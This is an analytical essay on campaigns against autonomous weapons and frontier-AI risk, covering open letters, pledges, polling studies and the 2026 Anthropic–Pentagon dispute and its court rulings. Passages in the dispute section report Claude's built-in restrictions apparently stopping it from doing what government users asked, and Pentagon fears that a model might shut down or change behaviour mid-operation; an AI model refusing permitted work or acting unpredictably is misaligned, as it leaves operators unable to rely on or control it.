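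Many journalists reported that the founders' letter called for a ban, although it did not. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, pointed out the mistake and quoted the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who thought the omission was "clearly intentional". The site guessed that the founders agreed about the danger but not about the solution, which was reasonable given how many kinds of company had signed.

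The letter's vagueness helped the arms campaign with the press. Human Rights Watch (2017) told delegates in Geneva that November that the letter was "consistent with the call for a ban", but it was also consistent with a voluntary code. In 2026 Tangermann still wrote, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, that the letter had called on the UN to ban the weapons. A diplomat who had read the letter would have known that it had not, and could have used the absence of the word "ban" against the campaigners.

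### A promise with no means of checking it

The Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge was firmer about what its signatories would do. They promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to help anyone else do so. They asked governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws". *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reports that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed at the launch. The launch announcement excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. By August 2026, the Institute counted 5,218 signatures.

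Google DeepMind signed the pledge as a company, and Hassabis signed it too. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. An opinion column in Business Standard called it troubling that Hassabis had put his name to Google's explanation. But the pledge was separate from Google's principles, so the change doesn't prove that anyone at DeepMind has broken the pledge.

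Musk's case is more awkward. He signed all three weapons appeals, and Fortune (2018) listed him as a board member of the institute that organised the pledge. In February 2026 his companies SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The Decoder reports that the contest's later phases include finding and engaging targets. Whether building such a swarm breaks the pledge depends on what the voice commands leave to the machine. A person who says "attack that tank" has chosen the target, but "clear that valley" may leave that choice to the drones.

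Nobody can settle such questions under the pledge, because it provides for no inspection, complaint or penalty. It still gives critics a standard, which they have quoted against both men. An arms campaigner who recruits a famous technologist for an appeal should expect to answer for that person's later contracts.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were CeSIA, The Future Society (a non-profit that works on AI governance) and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 people and 70 organisations as supporters. By the end of July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed, including Ahmet Üzümcü, former head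 of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of frontier models.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but does not specify which ones. It gives ten examples, none of which the campaign endorses. Six concern uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, and four concern the behaviour of AI systems, including self-replication and systems that nobody can shut down. The examples use "meaningful human control" in two senses.

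This openness makes the text easy to sign. An arms campaigner could support it without taking a view on self-replicating software, and an AI scientist could support it without opposing any weapon. But the same openness would let governments ban AI-generated child abuse images and AI help with biological weapons, leave out both autonomous weapons and loss of control, and fairly say that they had agreed on red lines.

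The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

"Independently" is an overstatement, because one campaign convened the workshops and all six areas correspond to examples on its website. Still, the list suggests that people who worry about extreme risks from AI are willing to count autonomous weapons among them.

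On 30 July 2026 the signatory organisations included PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety, but not the arms campaign's Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, PAX or Article 36. The closest to an arms campaign group was Peace Movement Aotearoa, a New Zealand peace group. None of the missing groups seems to have explained its absence. The organisers may never have asked them, or the groups may prefer not to sign texts that reach beyond their mandates. Whatever the reason, the best-known appeal to cover both dangers lacks the support of the organisations that know most about autonomous weapons.

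The deadline is less than four weeks away and governments have reached no agreement. The organisers had set a lower target in their list of next steps. They hoped that by the end of 2026 either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing governments would announce some, but there is no sign of either. In November, António Guterres asked countries to establish AI safeguards within a year, which would mean by late 2027.

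The campaign's account of its progress is also too hopeful in places. It counts US Vice President Vance among the political leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with the US rejection of international controls at the Security Council in September. The organisers' discussions of red lines with diplomats from over twenty countries are stronger evidence of progress, and some of those diplomats may use the examples later.

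### One demand or thirty-three

The Statement on Superintelligence came out on 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It is one sentence long and makes one demand, that superintelligence be prohibited until two conditions are met. When the statement had over 50,000 supporters, the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By August 2026 there were 134,015.

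The narrow demand let people with very different politics sign. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names among the signatories Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign behind the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could agree about superintelligence without discussing nuclear or autonomous weapons, on which they may well differ.

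Even a one-sentence appeal can blur when its supporters explain it. The text calls for a "prohibition", but Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll found that 5 per cent supported unregulated development, and that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. This didn't show what Tegmark claimed, because the 95 per cent who didn't support unregulated development would include people who were undecided and people who wanted some rules but had no objection to the goal.

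In March 2026 the same institute helped organise a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It has 33 principles, although AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34. The principles cover monopolies, family bonds, chatbots, privacy, legal personhood and the criminal liability of executives, among many other subjects. By early December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, teachers' and actors' unions, and evangelical leaders.

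None of the 33 principles deals with autonomous weapons. The closest one prohibits designing AI systems so that they can control weapons of mass destruction, which would still permit a drone that hunts individual soldiers. The declaration's "Meaningful Human Control" principle uses the phrase in the frontier campaign's sense, to mean the ability to understand, guide and override AI systems. So an institute that has campaigned against killer robots since 2015 didn't mention them in its widest-ranging appeal, and it hasn't said why. A coalition ranging from Bannon to Progressive Democrats of America may have been unable to agree on defence policy.

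The declaration's third principle repeats the October statement's prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word, but it is one of 33 principles. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), and AFP's report gave the same three examples of what the declaration demanded: no legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives. The prohibition, which had been the whole of the October statement, was not among them.

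A long text also attracts partial support. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, declared support for "the spirit" of the principles and added eight demands of its own about work. A legislator who meets one of the 313 organisations can't tell from its signature which principles it would fight for. But the declaration brought unions and churches into a debate that scientists had dominated, and a one-sentence statement on superintelligence might not have interested them as organisations. Comparing the numbers of signatures doesn't show which approach works better, because anyone may sign the October statement, while the declaration is open only to organisations and prominent individuals.

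The declaration's organisers also polled 1,004 likely voters. Eighty per cent chose "humans in charge" with strong oversight, and 10 per cent chose fast, lightly regulated AI. The most popular principle, supported by 83 per cent, was that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few politicians would disagree with that, even among those who voted against negotiations on autonomous weapons in October.

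### What messages do to public opinion

Some AI ethicists fear that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in the United States, and one also included people in Britain. One group read five headlines and short texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the New York Times.

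The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was much less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
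| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few apparent effects were likely to arise by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the one sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Reading about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make people care less about present harms, at least in the minutes afterwards.

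The result is reassuring for a joint appeal, but it addresses only part of the objection. The immediate harms the paper names include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not weapons. The experiments also measured what individuals thought after one reading, not how newspapers allocate coverage or foundations divide their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

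Opinion about autonomous weapons depends a good deal on context. Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed them, as Carpenter recalled in the Duck of Minerva (2016). *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment that built on this survey. Support rose among participants who learned that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Those who learned neither were mostly opposed, as in Carpenter's survey.

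Michael Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition meant autonomous weapons breached the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the public conscience. Carpenter objected that he had tested only arguments that favoured the weapons. He replied that her survey had already established the opposition, so it was more useful to test whether it would survive good counterarguments. He expected arguments against the weapons to increase opposition, but he hadn't tested any. His participants were also a convenience sample rather than a cross-section of the public.

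Defence ministries will make the same arguments that Horowitz tested, so a large majority in a poll commissioned by campaigners may shrink once a minister says the weapons will keep soldiers alive.

The most relevant recent survey complicates the case for an alliance. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The questions about risk included loss of control over people's lives and existential threats to humanity, so this group overlaps with the frontier campaign's natural audience.

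Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people who find AI dangerous want their own army to have it. That is plausible, but a one-time survey can't show what causes what, and the measure of risk also covered unemployment and voter manipulation. Still, the finding undercuts the assumption that people who come to fear AI will also oppose its military use. Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support for military AI, followed by hawkish views on the use of force.

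The same survey's results are more favorable to the arms campaign's central demand. In all nine countries, people were least willing to accept a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept that system, but their objection made little difference to their views of the other uses. An appeal against fully autonomous killing can therefore draw on public unease, but that unease weakens as the appeal widens to military AI in general.

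Nobody appears to have tested a combined appeal directly. Researchers could show one group a text about autonomous weapons, a second group a text about superintelligence and a third group both, then measure support for a weapons treaty and for limits on frontier AI. If the third group supported each measure as strongly as the group that read only the related text, the fear that joint appeals blur the message would look exaggerated.

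### From signatures to law

Signatures show that people agree with a text, and news coverage shows that editors find them interesting. A change in law needs governments to act, and by early December 2026 they had done little that any of the six appeals requested:

| Appeal | Request to governments | What governments have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | Ban offensive autonomous weapons | Began formal talks in 2017; no ban |
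| 2017 letter | Find a way to protect people | Continued the talks |
| 2018 pledge | Create norms, regulations and laws | Agreed on guiding principles in 2019; no treaty |
| Global Call | Agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | No agreement |
| Superintelligence statement | Prohibit development until conditions are met | No prohibition |
| March 2026 declaration | 33 principles, mostly for domestic law | Some overlap with older laws, such as the EU's labelling rules |

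The 2015 letter is the most likely to have had some influence. Seventeen months later, in December 2016, the parties to the CCW agreed to set up the formal expert group. But they had been discussing the weapons since 2014, and Human Rights Watch and others were already pressing them to do more. The letter may have helped by making the subject look urgent and technically serious, but it is just as possible that the parties would have set up the group without it.

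The 2017 letter had less chance to make a difference. The founders asked delegates to redouble their efforts at a meeting that governments had already rescheduled for November. When the meeting took place, Human Rights Watch complained that the year's work on the subject amounted to only one week.

Support for a ban grew slowly in this period. Conn counted 26 countries at the launch of the pledge, and the pledge's page later listed 30. Both counts include China, which defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban would hardly have affected it. According to the page, the countries took their positions independently of the pledge. No government appears to have credited one of the letters with changing its policy on a treaty.

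The General Assembly committee's vote in October 2026 is the closest either campaign has come to a legal advance. It concerned one subject and named the forum that should act, and coalition members had lobbied their own foreign ministries for more than a decade before it. Of the six appeals, only the 2017 letter was addressed to a body with the power to negotiate, and it didn't say what that body should negotiate.

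## Whether AI companies can be partners: the Anthropic dispute with the Pentagon

A technology company risks little by signing an appeal, but it can lose a lot by turning down a powerful customer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch and the Future of Life Institute both criticised the Pentagon's position. But Anthropic's reasons differed from the arms campaign's, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

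### From contract to ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

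That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, exchanged polite emails and draft clauses for three months while both organisations argued their case in public.

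On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

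At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label, which the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The formal letter reached the company later that day.

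### OpenAI's agreement and other companies' rules

OpenAI quickly signed its own deal. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the company accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI said it had kept some limits, including one against directing autonomous weapons. But the clause it published ruled that out only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could remove part of the limit without asking OpenAI. Human Rights Watch says Hegseth's January memo had apparently already dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

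In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI is a competitor, so he was not a neutral judge, but a promise to follow whatever rules the customer sets is much weaker than a promise not to supply a product for a particular use.

Other companies had already relaxed their rules. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise about weapons a year later. Google, OpenAI and xAI also won Pentagon agreements in 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, so Hegseth had alternatives.

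By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). That would include any classified use of Claude in Project Maven. The Pentagon was also introducing frontier models tuned for military work. If critics of this kind of retraining are right, it might lead to emergent misalignment.

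### How two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A district court in San Francisco heard the challenge under a 2010 defence procurement law, but only the federal appeals court in Washington could hear the challenge under a 2018 law on supply chain security.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | A supplier may restrict or manipulate a system, even openly and without ill intent |
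| Anthropic's limits on Claude | For military use, contract terms it can't enforce | Built into Claude, which had declined some government tasks |
| The Pentagon's motive | To punish public criticism | To obtain a contract term it considered essential |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Label under the 2010 law unlawful | Label under the 2018 law lawful, by two votes to one |

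The first difference is largely about wording. The 2010 law refers to an "adversary", and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found no evidence that Anthropic was one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority in Washington decided the 2018 law is about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being able to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

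The courts also described Claude differently. Lin found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model once it is in military use. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals judges noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

Differences between versions of Claude may explain part of this. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The military version has no separate filter that can block a request, though it could presumably still decline one because of its training.

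The disagreement about motive can't be explained this way. Lin relied on the timing and on Hegseth's words about Anthropic's "arrogance", while the appeals judges thought the contract term was reason enough. Both rulings can stand because each concerns a separate label under a separate law, and neither court can overrule the other.

In practice, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for military work, but contractors can use it for other work and other agencies can buy it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Lin had blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

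Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

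### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic said in February that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but it did not object to the weapons as such. It called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". It had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, which would mean helping to develop a kind of weapon that Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit.

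The company also said that such weapons lack the judgment of trained troops and need guardrails that "don't exist today". That is closer to the arms campaign's concern, but it too is about the present. Better models and proper oversight could remove both objections.

Michael later told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called them in real time. He cited the offer as proof that the company wanted a say in military operations. If his account is right, at least one of the two limits was not absolute, whereas someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill would not make exceptions.

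An argument from reliability could also end up favoring autonomous weapons. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in one strike out of 100 and a future machine does so in one out of 1,000. Anyone who opposed the machine only because it made too many mistakes would have a reason to prefer it to the soldiers. The arms campaign would still object when the target was a person, because its complaint is that a machine made the choice.

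Amodei has given another reason, which would be stronger if the machines were reliable. In a January essay he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and wanted firm limits on how democracies use AI against their own people. An automated army that always obeyed would be more useful to a would-be dictator than one that often failed. But in the February statement, Anthropic appealed to democratic values mainly when discussing surveillance, and based its refusal on weapons mostly on the state of the technology.

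Anthropic's position on surveillance had a different gap, because it protected Americans while the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work. When a reader posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everyone else was fine. Another complained that the company's critics seldom acknowledged its difficult choices. An international coalition that objects to reducing people to data would find it hard to adopt a limit based on nationality.

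### The campaigners

Human Rights Watch treated the Pentagon's decision as a reason for governments, which were meeting in Geneva that week, to strengthen the draft treaty. It argued that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for them, and that biased software could harm some groups more than others. Better technology might weaken the arguments about civilians and bias. Human Rights Watch didn't mention dignity or the principle that a machine should not decide to kill, so its public response was closer to Anthropic's reasoning than its wider campaign is.

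The Future of Life Institute argued more directly from principle. In its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark called fully autonomous weapons an affront to dignity and liberty. He said they would be dangerous even if they worked well, because they could escalate a conflict and spread to terrorists. He wanted a worldwide ban, and he wanted legislators to write the two limits into law rather than leave people's rights "at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

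A frontier group therefore defended the arms campaign's position at least as firmly as a leading arms group did, which is encouraging for an alliance on this one demand. But on the day Hegseth turned against Anthropic, Tegmark also praised OpenAI for standing up for the principle, when OpenAI was about to sign its own contract. Campaigns would do better to read a company's contract before praising the company.

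Praising Anthropic is also awkward for the institute because the company builds some of the world's most capable models, while the institute wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Anthropic could be its partner on weapons but its opponent on a halt. An arms group has less of this problem because it has no position on how capable Claude should become, but it would share the problem if it joined a common platform.

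### Technology workers and frontier safety writers

In an open letter titled *We Will Not Be Divided*, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands on the same two uses. After Hegseth applied the label, 38 people who work on AI filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that the penalties would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI, including "catastrophic misuse". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed with the appeals court in a personal capacity.

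The workers were willing to support a competitor, and some of them know the models' failings better than any campaigner or diplomat. But their letter didn't stop OpenAI from accepting the Pentagon's terms. Google's staff had more success over Project Maven in 2018, but Google later dropped its promise on weapons. Workers can supply evidence and embarrass their employers, but they can't hold a company to a commitment for long.

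*Emergent misalignment and the Anthropic dispute* tried to show that the dispute was a frontier safety issue, but it had no evidence on the weapons side. Other frontier safety writers had good reason to want a different test case, because neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned whether people can correct Claude or switch it off. Also, if a general model is poorly suited to directing a weapon, as an OpenAI employee wrote on his blog, Anthropic was risking its relationship with the government over a use that might never have made technical sense.

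The dispute also did political damage. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", the kind of label that the reader of Transformer had feared would be attached to AI safety in general. In court, however, Anthropic drew support from well beyond the left, including from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union.

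An alliance could not simply take over that coalition, because many of these groups were defending free speech, fair procedure or the rights of contractors and would not necessarily support a treaty on autonomous weapons. The former officials came closest to the arms campaign's concerns when they complained that the Pentagon had not reconciled its demand with America's commitment to follow international law when it uses military AI.

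### The Pentagon's argument

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If he meant it, the two sides barely disagreed about what the military should do with Claude, and their dispute was over who should have the final say.

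Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the conservative America First Policy Institute, put the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought that a supplier of vital technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The appeals court was similarly worried that a model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

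According to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to another Pentagon supplier questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Officers might still worry, because a commander could reasonably want to know before an operation starts whether a supplier might object.

Both campaigns have reasons to accept much of this argument. Arms campaigners want public law that binds every army, and many frontier AI campaigners already think a few companies have too much power over the future. Nobody elected Amodei, and Anthropic itself agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

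The argument is weaker where it relies on the word "lawful". The United States has no statute that specifically prohibits fully autonomous weapons, and its diplomats have opposed a treaty that would. Allowing any lawful use therefore leaves most of the decision to military policy, which a defence secretary can change. Parnell's assurance also counts somewhat against the ultimatum, because a Pentagon that really didn't want such weapons would have lost little by saying so in the contract.

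The government's right to decide does not include a right to punish. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the change. Besides ending a contract, the label led more than a hundred business customers to contact the company with doubts about working with it, and Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A smaller company that saw this might not risk refusing the government.

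In his memo supporting the label, Michael called Claude a "black box" that might hide biases or change its behaviour during a war. Frontier campaigners fear something similar, though he blamed the company and they worry about the model. The government later conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The same worry must then apply to the models that replaced it.

### What a company's policy can and can't do

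Anthropic's refusal applied only to its own models. Most autonomous weapons don't need a frontier model, so the refusal probably didn't keep any drones off the battlefield. Anthropic's two limits also didn't rule out AI-proposed targets, which is how Maven came to include Claude. The limits would have allowed an officer 45 seconds to approve each target, as long as a person made the final decision.

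The district court found that Anthropic also had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude and no technical means of enforcing the contract's limits. A law could give a legislature, court or independent inspector the power to demand records, though inspecting military software would still be difficult. It would also apply equally to Anthropic, OpenAI and a company that has never published a policy.

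The dispute still gave campaigners useful evidence, because a leading developer said publicly, against its commercial interest, that models like its own are unfit to run autonomous weapons. A delegate in Geneva can cite this when told that the technology will soon make such weapons safe. The two campaigns could also jointly ask every developer to publish the military-use terms of its contracts and to let staff testify about the models' failures. Companies could agree to this without joining either campaign.

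A law that barred frontier models from selecting and attacking people without human approval would be a more ambitious shared demand. The arms campaign could support it on principle, the Future of Life Institute for reasons of principle and security, and Anthropic because present models make mistakes. But the agreement would be brittle in Stix and Maas's sense, because Anthropic could leave as soon as it judged its models reliable enough, and might then argue persuasively for repeal. Arms campaigners would need to resist any clause that let the ban expire once models passed a test, even though Anthropic might not support the law without one.
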